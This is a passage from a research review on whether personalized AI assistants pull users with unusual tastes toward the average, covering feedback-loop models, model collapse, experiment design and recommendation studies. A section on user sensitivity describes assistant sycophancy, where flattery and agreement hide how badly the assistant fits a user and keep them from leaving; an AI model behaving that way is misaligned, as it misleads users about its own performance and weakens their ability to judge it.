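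If b is 3 and both c and θ are 1, each writer chooses a λ of two thirds, but the group's total payoff would be highest at a λ of one half. Diversity, measured by squared distances, would be 2.25 times as high at one half as at two thirds. Refusing to use the model doesn't protect a writer from this loss, because the contrast with other people shrinks as those people conform.

The result depends on several assumptions. It applies to a fixed model that everyone shares, and Thejaswi and colleagues don't extend it to personalized models. It also assumes that writers' quirks are unrelated. If two writers share a quirk and the one already nearer the norm conforms further, they become easier to tell apart, so the other writer gains. And if nobody values standing out, which may be nearly true for office memos but probably isn't for poems, θ is 0 and the extra conformity disappears.

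### When tastes themselves drift

The loop settles because the user brings the same taste of 10 to every round. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes two classic models of opinion that show how much this matters. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their neighbours, and under mild conditions everyone ends up with the same opinion. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people also keep some weight on their initial opinion, and disagreement usually persists.

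Real tastes probably fall somewhere between these cases. As an illustration that doesn't come from any of the papers, suppose that the user's underlying taste moves 10% of the way toward their behaviour each round, and that behaviour settles quickly at 75% of whatever the taste currently is. Each round then closes 10% of a gap that is 25% of the taste:

new taste = taste × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.975 × taste

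The user's distance from the average halves about every 27 rounds, so a taste of 10 falls to 0.8 after 100 rounds. Any steady drift of taste toward behaviour, however slow, eventually ends in collapse if uptake is above 0 and the personal weight is below 1, unless something pulls the taste back.

The result changes if the taste also returns even modestly toward its original value each round, perhaps because of family, friends or books. If it returns 10% of the way, it settles at 8 and behaviour at 6. If it returns only 1% of the way, it settles at about 2.9 and behaviour at 2.1. The user in the second case has lost most of what made them unusual, though neither case is a complete collapse to the average.

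The length of a round matters as well. If the assistant updates its memory every week, 27 rounds take about half a year. If feedback comes only through a new model every six months, the same 27 rounds take more than 13 years, and many other things will have changed the user's taste by then.

Full personalization prevents this drift toward the average, but it holds users closer to who they used to be. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that learns only from its own user and pulls them toward a running average of their past values. If the user's values move at a steady speed, the assistant trails by that speed divided by its learning rate. For example, if someone's taste moves from 10 to 14 by 0.1 units a round, an assistant with a learning rate of 10%, meaning it closes 10% of the gap each round, ends up about one unit behind.

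### When the model learns from its own outputs

Collapse can also occur while tastes stay fixed, if the next model learns from what the last one produced instead of from what users did. A second illustration, also not from the papers, shows how. Users' tastes have a variance of 1 and never change. Each user sends one noisy signal, and the model shrinks it toward the average in the usual way. The developer then measures how much the outputs vary. That figure, the new prior variance, replaces the population variance in the next model's shrinkage formula:

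new prior variance = ρ² × (1 + noise variance)

If the noise variance is 1, the prior variance falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.22, then 0.07, and keeps falling toward 0. The user at 10 gets 5 on average in the first round, then 3.3, 1.8 and 0.6. Shrunken estimates always vary less than the tastes behind them, so the developer underestimates how much people differ. The next model therefore shrinks its estimates more, and its outputs vary even less.

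Clearer signals can stop the decline. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prior variance settles near 0.65, and the user at 10 gets about 7.2 instead of the original 8. To find the threshold, set the new variance equal to the old one, v, and write n for the noise variance:

v² − (1 − n) × v + n² = 0

This has a positive solution only if n, the noise variance as a fraction of the true variance in tastes, is at most one third. If n is larger, the prior variance collapses to 0. Even when the signals are clear enough to meet this condition, the prior variance continues to 0 if it falls below a critical level, which is about 0.10 when n is 0.25.

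The developer can avoid this collapse by fitting the prior to the users' raw signals and subtracting the noise variance. When the noise variance is 1, the signals have a variance of 2, so the subtraction gives the correct value of 1 every time. Forgetting to subtract it would make the model give individual signals too much weight, but wouldn't lead to collapse.

This remedy needs a good estimate of the noise, and it works perfectly only if the model hasn't influenced the signals. Even if it has, fixed tastes limit how alike users become. With an uptake of 0.4, at least 60% of each user's distance from the average remains in their behaviour, so the variance of that behaviour can't fall below 0.36.

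Developers are unlikely to deliberately refit a prior to the model's outputs. The same mistake is easier to miss when they train on the model's drafts that users accepted, treating them as examples of what users wanted.

Asking users to choose among several outputs may not solve the problem either. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which a model produces candidates, a simulated audience selects the ones it prefers, and a new model learns from the selection. The audience's preferences also drift toward what the model produces. In one experiment, the model generated small pictures in ten classes and the audience initially preferred aeroplanes. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the audience initially preferred cats, the output moved toward cats instead.

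This pattern mostly held when the audience's preferences drifted faster or slower, so selection seems to have caused most of the collapse. A writer who edits a draft can put back something the model left out, but someone who only picks from a list can't bring back a rare option once it stops appearing there.

Outside data can prevent the collapse. When 90% of each round's training pictures came from a fixed, evenly balanced collection, all ten classes stayed close to 10%, whichever preference the audience started with. When half did, the four classes that Wei and colleagues report separately ended between 5.9% and 7.7%.

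They also prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome, but the proof requires far too much of it to guide an operator. Even for an audience that chooses almost at random, the proof requires more than five sixths of the data to come from outside. At the settings of the picture experiment, it would allow fewer than one picture in ten billion to be one the audience selected. The evidence that 90% is enough therefore comes from the experiment, which mostly used a single run per setting. The audience also has one shared preference, so the model shows how rare content disappears but not what happens to an unusual user.

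### When users decide how much to explain

In the refitting example, every user's signal is equally noisy, whatever the model does. Castro and colleagues instead let users choose whether to accept the default output, explain what they want, or do the work by hand. Explaining takes effort equal to c times the amount of information the user conveys, and working by hand takes a fixed amount of effort.

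When the population has a standard deviation of 5 and c equals the population variance, their formulas show that everyone within about 4.3 units of the average, or 61% of users, accepts the default. A user at 4 therefore gets 0. A user at 5 explains a little and gets 2.5 on average, while the user at 10 explains much more and gets 7.8.

How many people leave depends heavily on how much effort it takes to work by hand. If that effort is 1.4 times the population variance, only people more than about 20 units from the average leave, or roughly one in 20,000. If it is 0.85 times the variance, almost a third leave, including the user at 10. A fairly small change in how tedious a task is can therefore determine whether unusual users' own work reaches the next model's training data.

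To study the feedback loop, Castro and colleagues replace the model's prior in each round with the distribution of everyone's finished work from the round before. They first assume that nobody can leave. The variance of the outputs falls most in the first round, when most people accept the default. It recovers slightly in the next, because users explain more to correct a model that now underestimates how much they differ. It then declines steadily in what Castro and colleagues call a "death spiral". As the prior narrows, explaining an unusual taste takes more effort, so more people accept the default.

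If the variance reaches zero and everyone still uses the AI, it stays at zero. The AI combines its prior with a user's description by multiplying probabilities. If the prior gives every output but one a probability of zero, those outputs still have a probability of zero whatever the user describes.

The decline toward the average is uneven. People with unusual tastes describe them in more detail than people with common ones, so their outputs cluster some way out from the centre, and the next model treats those clusters as types of user. For example, the prior might shrink to three points, with 60% of people at 0 and 20% each at 6 and −6. If the user at 10 describes their taste vaguely, with a noise variance of 25, a signal of 10 yields an output of about 3.8. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter raises the output to almost 6, but no description can raise it above 6. The model treats the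 more precise description as stronger evidence that the user belongs at 6, and the resulting output strengthens that cluster in the next round.

Users could thus sort into a few types before they all become alike, and an operator who looked only at the average distance between users might miss this sorting. Castro and colleagues prove the attraction toward clusters for one round with a three-point prior. They rely on simulations for the full process because the prior soon becomes too complicated to analyse.

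### How users can stop the spiral

When people can leave, the AI eventually serves the most unusual users so poorly that they do the work themselves. Their undistorted work goes into the next prior and restores the extremes. The AI then serves unusual tastes better, people come back, and the variance starts to fall again. In simulations where working by hand took a lot of effort, the variance rose and fell in such cycles.

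Castro and colleagues prove that if this cost is finite, the variance either stays above some positive level or keeps oscillating. It therefore can't collapse permanently, though it could still fall close to zero at times. The swings were much smaller in a version where people looked at the output before deciding whether to keep it, because they rejected bad outputs earlier.

Extra effort can also protect variety when nobody leaves. With a three-point prior, the variance never collapses if explaining is easy enough, because users explain more as the AI gets worse. If users keep their effort fixed, the variance goes to zero however easy explaining is. In the refitting example, fixed effort led to collapse only when the noise exceeded a third of the true variance. The shape of the prior probably explains the difference, because an output can never lie beyond the outermost point of a three-point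 prior, while a normal distribution has no such limit.

Both of these brakes require users to notice that the AI fits them badly. Castro and colleagues assume that people know the AI's prior and can predict its errors. Tomašev and colleagues consider what happens if they can't. In their model, the chance that someone uses an assistant falls as the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them grows:

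chance of use = e^(−γ × (1 − s) × gap²)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to a bad fit, and s is the assistant's sycophancy, or how much its flattery and agreement hide the gap. If γ is 5 and the gap is 0.5, an honest assistant keeps 29% of such users, while one with a sycophancy of 0.8 keeps 78%. Their equations don't reduce the assistant's influence when people use it less, so they don't directly show that sycophancy speeds up convergence. But in Castro and colleagues' model, the spiral stops when users leave, and sycophancy would make them less likely to leave.

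### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The most pessimistic assumption in Castro and colleagues' loop is that each new prior comes entirely from the latest round's work. Companies can also keep older data and collect text that people wrote without the assistant. In the refitting example with a noise variance of 1, suppose that 10% of the data in every round reflects uninfluenced tastes. The prior variance then stops at about 0.12 instead of going to 0, so an operator can avoid collapse and still serve unusual users very badly. The user at 10 gets only 1.1 on average, compared with 5 if there were no loop. With half the data uninfluenced, the variance settles near 0.66 and the same user gets 4.

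The pull toward the average also depends on how the model chooses its output. In both Castro and colleagues' model and the refitting example, the AI returns the average of what the user might want. It could instead sample from the plausible options in proportion to how likely they are. Castro and colleagues expect sampling to reduce homogenization without removing it. In the refitting example, where all users send equally noisy signals, sampling would keep the variance at exactly 1 but double the expected squared error averaged over all users. The outputs would be as varied as the population, but many of the unusual ones would go to people who didn't want them.

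Some of the other simplifications seem less important. Castro and colleagues repeated their simulations with evenly spread tastes and with two separate groups of users, and diversity still declined when everyone used the AI. They also assume that explaining a preference takes everyone the same effort, and they describe taste with a single number. If unusual users find it harder to explain themselves, for example because they are writing in a second language, they would accept the default more often than the model predicts. Someone unusual in several ways has more to explain, so they may correct the assistant's tone but not its choice of examples.

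In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, some variety survives because writers' preferred styles never change. The model also leaves out colleagues, books and everything else that shapes how people write. Those influences could keep people's writing varied or draw it toward a different norm.

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the users' behavior. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares several recommenders while varying the adoption rate, which is how often simulated shoppers follow the recommendations. With LightGCN and MultiVAE, shoppers became much more alike as adoption rose. With NeuMF and Item-KNN, high adoption made them less alike. At an adoption rate of 0.8, similarity rose steadily over 24 rounds of retraining under LightGCN and stayed flat under NeuMF. An operator who knows only the adoption rate therefore can't tell whether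 their users are becoming more or less alike.

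## Measuring whether users are being pulled toward the average

Operators can't work out from equations which way a real product's users are moving, so someone has to measure it. This requires a score for something that people want to different degrees, such as formality in emails. It also requires a good estimate of what that score would have been without the assistant, which is harder to get.

### Choosing what to measure

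Suppose a team scores the formality of users' emails, and the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely users differ) of 5. A user who scores 10 is then 2 standard deviations above the average.

The most direct measure is each user's distance from the population average. The team should calculate that average before the test begins and use the same value throughout. Otherwise, if everyone else moves from 0 to 3, a user who stays at 10 will seem to have moved 3 units toward the average. A single scale also misses changes in other traits. For example, someone's emails might stay just as formal but lose their odd jokes.

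Another option is to measure the spread between people, such as the standard deviation of everyone's scores or the overlap between pairs of users that Chaney and colleagues measured. Spread shows whether the population is becoming more alike, but it can hide what happens to a minority. In a bell-shaped population, about one person in 22 is more than 2 standard deviations from the average. If each of them moved a tenth of the way to the average and nobody else moved, the overall standard deviation would fall by only 2.5%. Spread can also stay high while people sort into a few types, so the whole distribution is worth plotting.

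The range of one person's choices detects narrowing but not homogenization. On Spotify, the two moved in opposite directions.

Rank-order agreement measures how well the model predicts a user's preferences. The user ranks several drafts, and the model ranks the same drafts as it predicts the user would. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four drafts make six pairs, so a model that gets five right scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A low τ shows that the model misjudges the user, but not whether it errs toward the average, which the team can check by comparing the model's ranking with the typical user's. τ can rise because the model predicts the user better or because the user's preferences have shifted toward the model's rankings, so the team also needs rankings that users made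 before they had the assistant.

Users should judge the drafts themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers written with and without memories from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model predicted their clear preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalized answer much more often than they did. A team that relied on the model's judgments would probably overestimate how well personalization suits people.

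### Why unusual users look more ordinary the second time

*Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) illustrates the main trap with the pulse rates of 185 students. Two classmates measured each student during the same class, and the average was about 73 beats per minute. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second, although nothing had happened to them in between.

An extreme reading usually reflects both an unusual person and an error in the same direction, and the error is unlikely to repeat. The resulting drift toward the average is called regression to the mean. Its size depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

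expected distance on retest = reliability × first measured distance

If a measure has a reliability of 0.7, users who score 2 standard deviations from the average will average 1.4 on retest, even if the assistant has no influence on them. On the email scale, they go from 10 to 7. A team that followed only its most unusual users would see them lose 30% of their distance from the average, and could easily blame the assistant.

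Reliability equals the personal weight ρ in the shrinkage formula. A model that shrinks a signal of 10 to 7 is therefore correct on average for people who measure 10. The forecast is too low for people whose taste really is 10, and the team needs to find out whether their behaviour then moves toward 7.

A control group solves most of the problem. Its unusual members also regress toward the mean, so the difference between the groups measures the assistant's effect. If the unusual members of both groups start at an average of 2.0, and the controls fall to 1.4 while the assistant's users fall to 1.3, the assistant accounts for 0.1 of the users' drop and regression for the other 0.6.

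Bland also recommends two baseline measurements, one to pick the unusual users and another to serve as their starting point. If people who score 10 on the first average 7 on the second, and still average 7 three months later, there is no sign of a pull. The two measurements should be far enough apart that people have forgotten their earlier answers.

Subtracting each person's starting score from their final score, as analysts often do, brings the problem back. A group that happens to start further out will tend to fall further, and the subtraction combines the errors of both measurements. Bland advises comparing the groups' final scores and adjusting statistically for the baseline.

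### How repeatable preferences are

A reliability of 0.7 may be optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time where they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that one choice is weak evidence of a person's preferences.

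People have no preference at all on some questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in human feedback data used to train models. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Dropping such erratic raters can shift the average against which a team judges everyone else. In a dataset about harmful requests, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

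People's decisions can also become simpler without any assistant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Participants changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions, depending on the dilemma. In two groups, together about half the sample, people also tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. If they had been using an assistant in a study with no control group, this would have looked like narrowing caused by the assistant.

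The problem is worst when tastes are inferred from a short history. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used ratings from 1,396 people, with a median of six conversations each, to estimate how much each person cared about features such as length. People did differ consistently, but estimates from two random halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.021. At that reliability, users who scored 2 standard deviations from the mean would average 0.04 on retest, which could look as if the assistant had made them more alike. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

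General statements of preference seem even more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure probably overstates stability, because agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same thing again unprompted.

Before running an experiment, the team should have some users do the same tasks twice to estimate the reliability of its own score. Averaging over more tasks will raise the reliability. If one task has a reliability of 0.7, the average of four has about 0.9.

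It also helps to have users rate something that never changes. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 participants rated the same human-written research idea in both rounds of the study. An email team could ask users to rate the same email each time. If users rate it as more formal in June than in March, they have changed how they use the scale.

### An experiment that isolates the pull

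The team randomly assigns new users to one of three versions of the assistant. The first doesn't personalize, the second personalizes from a population prior, and the third personalizes using only the person's own data. Based on the previous section's figures for an uptake of 0.4, the user at 10 would settle at 6 without personalization, at 7.5 with a population prior and a personal weight of 0.5, and at 10 with only their own data.

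The generic assistant therefore still influences the group without personalization, and in this example it pulls hardest. A personalized assistant could pull less than the generic one and still move the user by 2.5 units. To learn whether the assistant pulls people at all, the team needs a fourth group that works without an assistant.

The own-data version can only be approximate, because the underlying language model learned from many people's writing. It also needs a long history from each person. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, and the most useful personal information they tried improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points. Keswani and colleagues had at least 180 answers from each person, and their models trained on one person's answers made fewer errors than a model trained on everyone's, although the two kinds of model also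 differed in design.

The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Measure everyone twice before they use the assistant. Existing users are less suitable, because the assistant may already have changed their baseline.
2. Use the first measurement to sort people into bands, such as under 1, 1 to 2, and over 2 standard deviations from the average. Randomize within each band, as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests for clinical trials.
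3. Give all groups the same instructions, interface and tasks.
4. Repeat the measurement every few weeks.
5. Take the assistant away from everyone, and test them immediately and again some weeks later.

The middle band matters because Castro and colleagues' model predicts the worst mismatch among moderately unusual users. Early effects can mislead, so repeated measurement matters too. In Thejaswi and colleagues' simulations, diversity dipped and then partly recovered. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) likewise note that a short-term result doesn't always predict the effect once users have adapted to a product.

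*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing trial. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant that either knew nothing about them, remembered earlier sessions, or had a summary of their questionnaire answers. The trial measured outcomes such as closeness to and reliance on the AI, not whether people became more alike. In all three groups, participants grew to feel closer to the assistant and find it more useful. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited personalization with effects that came mostly from repeated use.

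Their results also show how an accidental difference between versions can affect a trial. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the assistant's advice than the control group was, even though the memory version had no stored memories yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its extra instructions on how to personalize may explain this.

About 10% of the people who completed the first session dropped out before the end. The rates were similar in each group, but different kinds of people may have left each one. If unusual users quit the pooled version more often, the remaining users will look more ordinary even if nobody has changed. The team should therefore try to give the final test to everyone it assigned to a group, including those who quit.

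The final test checks whether the assistant changed users' underlying preferences or only the ones they express. If the groups differ while using the assistant but not after losing access to it, the assistant probably changed only their expressed preferences. A difference that persists for weeks suggests that underlying preferences changed, but it could also reflect lost skill. Someone who hasn't written a playful email for a year may still want to send one but find it hard to write. To rule this out, the team can also ask people to choose between finished drafts, unlabelled and in random order, so that every option takes the same effort.

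Each person tries only one version, although having everyone try each version in turn might seem more efficient. Any lasting change from one version would carry over into the next, and the final test is meant to detect such changes.

### Keeping the groups' data apart

Random assignment isn't enough if all versions learn from the same data. If people in one group start writing more alike, their emails can change the prior that the assistant uses for another group. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this symbiosis bias and finds that its severity depends on which algorithms the test compares.

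The usual remedy is to update each version only on data from its own group. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes complete isolation as often infeasible. Isolation also leaves each model with less data, which can make it perform worse. A population prior learned from 2,000 people may serve unusual users worse than one learned from two million, so the test could overstate the full product's harm.

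Comparing the three versions shows whether a population prior pulls users toward the average, but not how much of the pull comes from feedback. To measure this, the team can split the population-prior group in half. One half gets a model that keeps learning from emails written with the assistant, and the other gets a model that updates just as often on the same amount of text written without it. If the first half moves further toward the average than the second, retraining on influenced behaviour is the likely cause.

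### How many people the experiment needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations of the outcome. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect an extra shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the team needs about 1,570 unusual users per group.

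On the email scale, 0.1 standard deviations is 0.5 units, the amount that feedback added to the loss of the user at 10 in the previous section. That user's total loss was 2.5 units, or 0.5 standard deviations, and about 63 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of that size. Showing that an assistant pulls people toward the average is therefore much easier than showing that the feedback loop makes the pull worse.

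Finding unusual users is the most expensive part of the study. If they must be at least 2 standard deviations from the average, filling three groups of 1,570 requires screening more than 100,000 people. To allow for 10% dropout, each group should start with about 1,740. If the second baseline has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the number needed to about 1,180 per group, before allowing for dropout.

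Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations among all participants, and ended with about 330 per group. A random sample of that size would include only about 15 people per group who are more than 2 standard deviations from the average. Such a sample could reliably detect a pull toward the average among those people only if the pull was at least about one standard deviation, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that they weren't being pulled.

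A team that can't screen so many people could analyse everyone and test whether baseline scores predict final scores less strongly in one group than in another. With a reliability of 0.7 and about 3,200 users per group, this test could detect a pull of 0.1 standard deviations on people who score 2 standard deviations from the average. The calculation assumes that the pull grows in proportion to distance from the average, which Castro and colleagues' model gives reason to doubt.

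### How weaker designs mislead

Companies often release a model in some places before others. If Canada gets an assistant in March and Australia in June, researchers can compare emails from the two countries in the months between. But Canadian emails might have changed that spring anyway, and the company may have chosen Canada because its users were already enthusiastic. Data can also leak between countries. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* describes evidence that data from countries with a new algorithm affected recommendations in countries without it. After June, there is no group without the assistant left to compare against. Randomizing the order of release across many regions, and measuring each region several times before release, would make this design much stronger.

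Logs are even cheaper, but they usually lack a baseline from before the assistant. They also omit what people do elsewhere and lose track of people who leave. A simple check can reveal regression to the mean, which also appears when measurements are compared in reverse order. Bland's students with a second reading between 55 and 65 had averaged 65 on the first. A team can pick the users who are unusual now and look up their scores from a year ago. If they were closer to the average then, by about as much as last year's unusual users are now, regression probably explains the pattern. Even a clear difference between the two shifts would show only that the population had become more or less varied, not that the assistant caused the change.

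Simulating users avoids having to recruit people, but simulations are least accurate about individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and written preferences. Across the whole sample, the simulated scores for the four models they compared correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with real people's scores. For individuals, however, the rank correlation (τ) between simulated and real rankings averaged 0.22 when GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. The corresponding figure for people's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations was 0.57.

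The simulated users also differed much less from one another than real people did, so they are a poor stand-in for someone at 10. The order of the options also influenced them heavily. When they held their own conversations, they preferred the model listed first 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%. Real people chose the model in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. If a product tends to list popular options first, simulated users could make uptake look far higher than it is.

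The simulated users even reversed the direction of one feedback effect. When real users became more flattering and agreeable, the model tended to become more so in its next reply, but with simulated users it became less so. GPT-4o is an old model and the role-play was basic, so newer simulators may do better, but a team would have to check them against real unusual users before trusting them.

Simulated data are more useful for testing the analysis. A team can generate artificial scores with the noise it expects, add a pull of 0.1 standard deviations, and see how often its method detects the pull. It should then rerun the analysis without the pull. If the method still detects one, the team has probably failed to correct for regression to the mean.

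## Whether personalized assistants make unusual users' results more ordinary

The loop starts when a user wants 10 and the assistant offers something closer to 0. A direct test would compare what unusual users receive with what they would have chosen themselves, and check whether the gap grows with their distance from the average. Most researchers have tested only part of this, measuring how popular an assistant's choices are, how well a model predicts rare preferences, or how many options an answer contains.

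### Rewriting without personalization

An assistant that knows nothing about its user has a personal weight of 0, so it should pull hardest toward ordinary results. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release. The models got neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct the grammar. The meaning barely changed, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, with some exceptions. For example, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the research papers, the variance rose by 23%, although this could be chance.

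If rewriting moved every writer toward the average by the same proportion, a 21–50% fall in variance would leave the user at 10 between 7.1 and 8.9. The figures don't show whether the shift was proportional, so the most unusual writers may have moved more or less than this.

The models also seem to have pulled writers toward a particular style, which wasn't necessarily the average one. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their writing, then ran them on the rewritten texts. Accuracy dropped by about six percentage points, and the classifiers more often mistook authors for being older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. Rewriting might therefore change a typical writer's style more than that of a writer who is unusual in the same way as the model.

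Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 778,000 stories, local news articles and research abstracts from 2018 onward. Variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's launch. But it had already been declining in the abstracts, and the amount of AI-written text in the news articles didn't predict later declines. These trends depend on how many people used the tools as well as on what the tools produced, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence about the first link.

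### Choosing between things a person already likes

An assistant that makes choices for people gives a closer test of preferences. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, used data from 1,000 US Facebook users who had each followed at least 110 pages. They drew 50 pairs of pages from those each user already followed and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. The generic version had no information about the user. The personalized version had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile written from their status updates.

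The researchers measured distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. In their data, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. They compared each agent's picks with a coin flip between the two pages. The generic agent lowered distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations, and the personalized agent lowered it by 0.08. Personalization thus cut the shift toward popular pages by more than half.

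The range of topics, such as music, sports or television, narrowed more with the personalized agent (by 0.31 standard deviations) than with the generic one (0.21). A second measure of range, how much the typical followers' personalities varied from page to page, fell slightly with the personalized agent and rose slightly with the generic one.

Because the user followed both pages, even an agent that always picked the more popular one could only offer something that fit the user's taste. An agent free to choose any page might steer users toward popular pages much more strongly. But the coin flip is the right comparison only if people like all their pages equally. Someone who follows both Beyoncé and a page about grilling may like Beyoncé more, in which case the popular pick is correct. The old Facebook records don't show which page people would have picked from each pair, only which pages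 they followed.

### Choosing from a full catalogue

In their second study, Matz and colleagues compared agents with people making the same choices. They recruited 348 participants, who each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person. The generic agent again had no information about the user, while the personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. This time, they measured popularity with data from outside sources, such as the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads.

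The generic agent's picks were more popular than people's own by 2.20 standard deviations, while the personalized agent's were less popular than people's own by 0.74. This suggests that personalized agents don't always pull users toward the ordinary.

The researchers also tried agents that saw the person's earlier picks in the same domain, such as films, and agents that saw both those picks and the ChatGPT summary. These agents had to recommend new items. Each agent chose either the whole set at once or one item at a time. The table gives the difference between each agent's picks and people's own, in standard deviations. "Range of content" is what Matz and colleagues call psychological diversity, but in this study it is based on differences between the items' descriptions, so it measures variety in subject matter more than in personality.

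| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Range of content | Range of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| ChatGPT summary | All at once | +0.74 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Earlier picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Both | All at once | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| ChatGPT summary | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
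| Earlier picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.65 | −0.83 |

Choosing one item at a time reduced variety for every agent, most of all for the one that worked only from the person's earlier picks. After each choice, the program added the new item to the list of things the person had supposedly chosen, then asked for another. This is a small feedback loop with no user in it, because the model's own output becomes evidence about the person's taste. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, since the generic agent's range of categories also shrank sharply and it was never told what it had already picked.

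Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing items one at a time and relying on domain-specific data both worsen the loss of distinctiveness and of variety, but their estimates for distinctiveness are more mixed. The agent that had only earlier picks chose slightly more popular items than people did when it chose all at once, but less popular items than people did when it chose one at a time. The feedback loop in choosing one at a time therefore narrowed each person's selection while moving it away from the mainstream.

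### What the baselines do to the result

The two studies appear to disagree about whether personalized agents make choices more ordinary. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the agents with. The first used random picks from pages each user followed. The second study's baselines included random picks from the whole catalogue, and the personalized agent's picks were 0.24 standard deviations less distinctive than those. If Matz and colleagues had used only random baselines, both studies would have shown personalized agents favouring popular items.

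The result reverses in the second study because people's own picks were even more popular, at 0.98 standard deviations below random. The catalogue deliberately mixed well-known titles with obscure ones, and people browsing 150 films probably tend to choose ones they've heard of. The agent received a description of every item, so it could match an obscure documentary to someone's interests as easily as a blockbuster.

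The agents may therefore have found items that people would have liked but overlooked, or they may have misjudged what people like. The comparison can't show which happened because it uses only lists of items and includes no participant ratings of the agents' picks.

A measure of popularity can also miss growing similarity between users. Suppose an agent recommends the same little-known beekeeping podcast to everyone who mentions gardening. Each user gets a distinctive recommendation by this measure, but their playlists become more alike. To test for homogenization, researchers would need to count how many items different users' lists have in common, as Chaney and colleagues did in their simulation.

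### Unusual people mostly don't get the unusual choices

Matz and colleagues checked whether participants whose own choices were more unusual also received more unusual choices from their agents, since an average can't show this. For most of the personalized agents, they generally didn't. Participants who chose a wide variety of items were also generally no more likely to receive a wide variety.

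This could hurt unusual users even when the average selection becomes more distinctive. Suppose that distinctiveness follows a bell curve and that an agent's picks are unrelated to how distinctive the person's own choices are. With the average shift of 0.74 standard deviations, the agent would give everyone about 3.7 on a scale where people's standard deviation is 5. The user at 10 would get the same 3.7 as a typical user at 0. About 23% of people would receive a more ordinary selection than the one they made themselves.

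Of the evidence from Matz and colleagues, this fits the first link most closely, but it differs from shrinkage. Shrinkage with a personal weight near 0 would give everyone the population average, whereas these agents appear to have given everyone about equally unusual results, which were more unusual than what people typically chose.

The exception was the agent that saw people's earlier picks in the same domain, particularly when it made all its picks at once. Its picks tracked how distinctive each person was much better than the other agents' picks did, and it was the only personalized agent in the table whose picks were more popular than people's own. Together, these results look more like ordinary shrinkage toward the average.

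Both findings are exploratory, and measurement error could affect them. A dozen films is a small sample of anyone's taste, so regression to the mean would weaken the correlation even for a perfect agent. The error could also make the agent with access to earlier picks look better than it is, because the researchers used those picks to score the person.

### Whether models predict rare preferences less accurately

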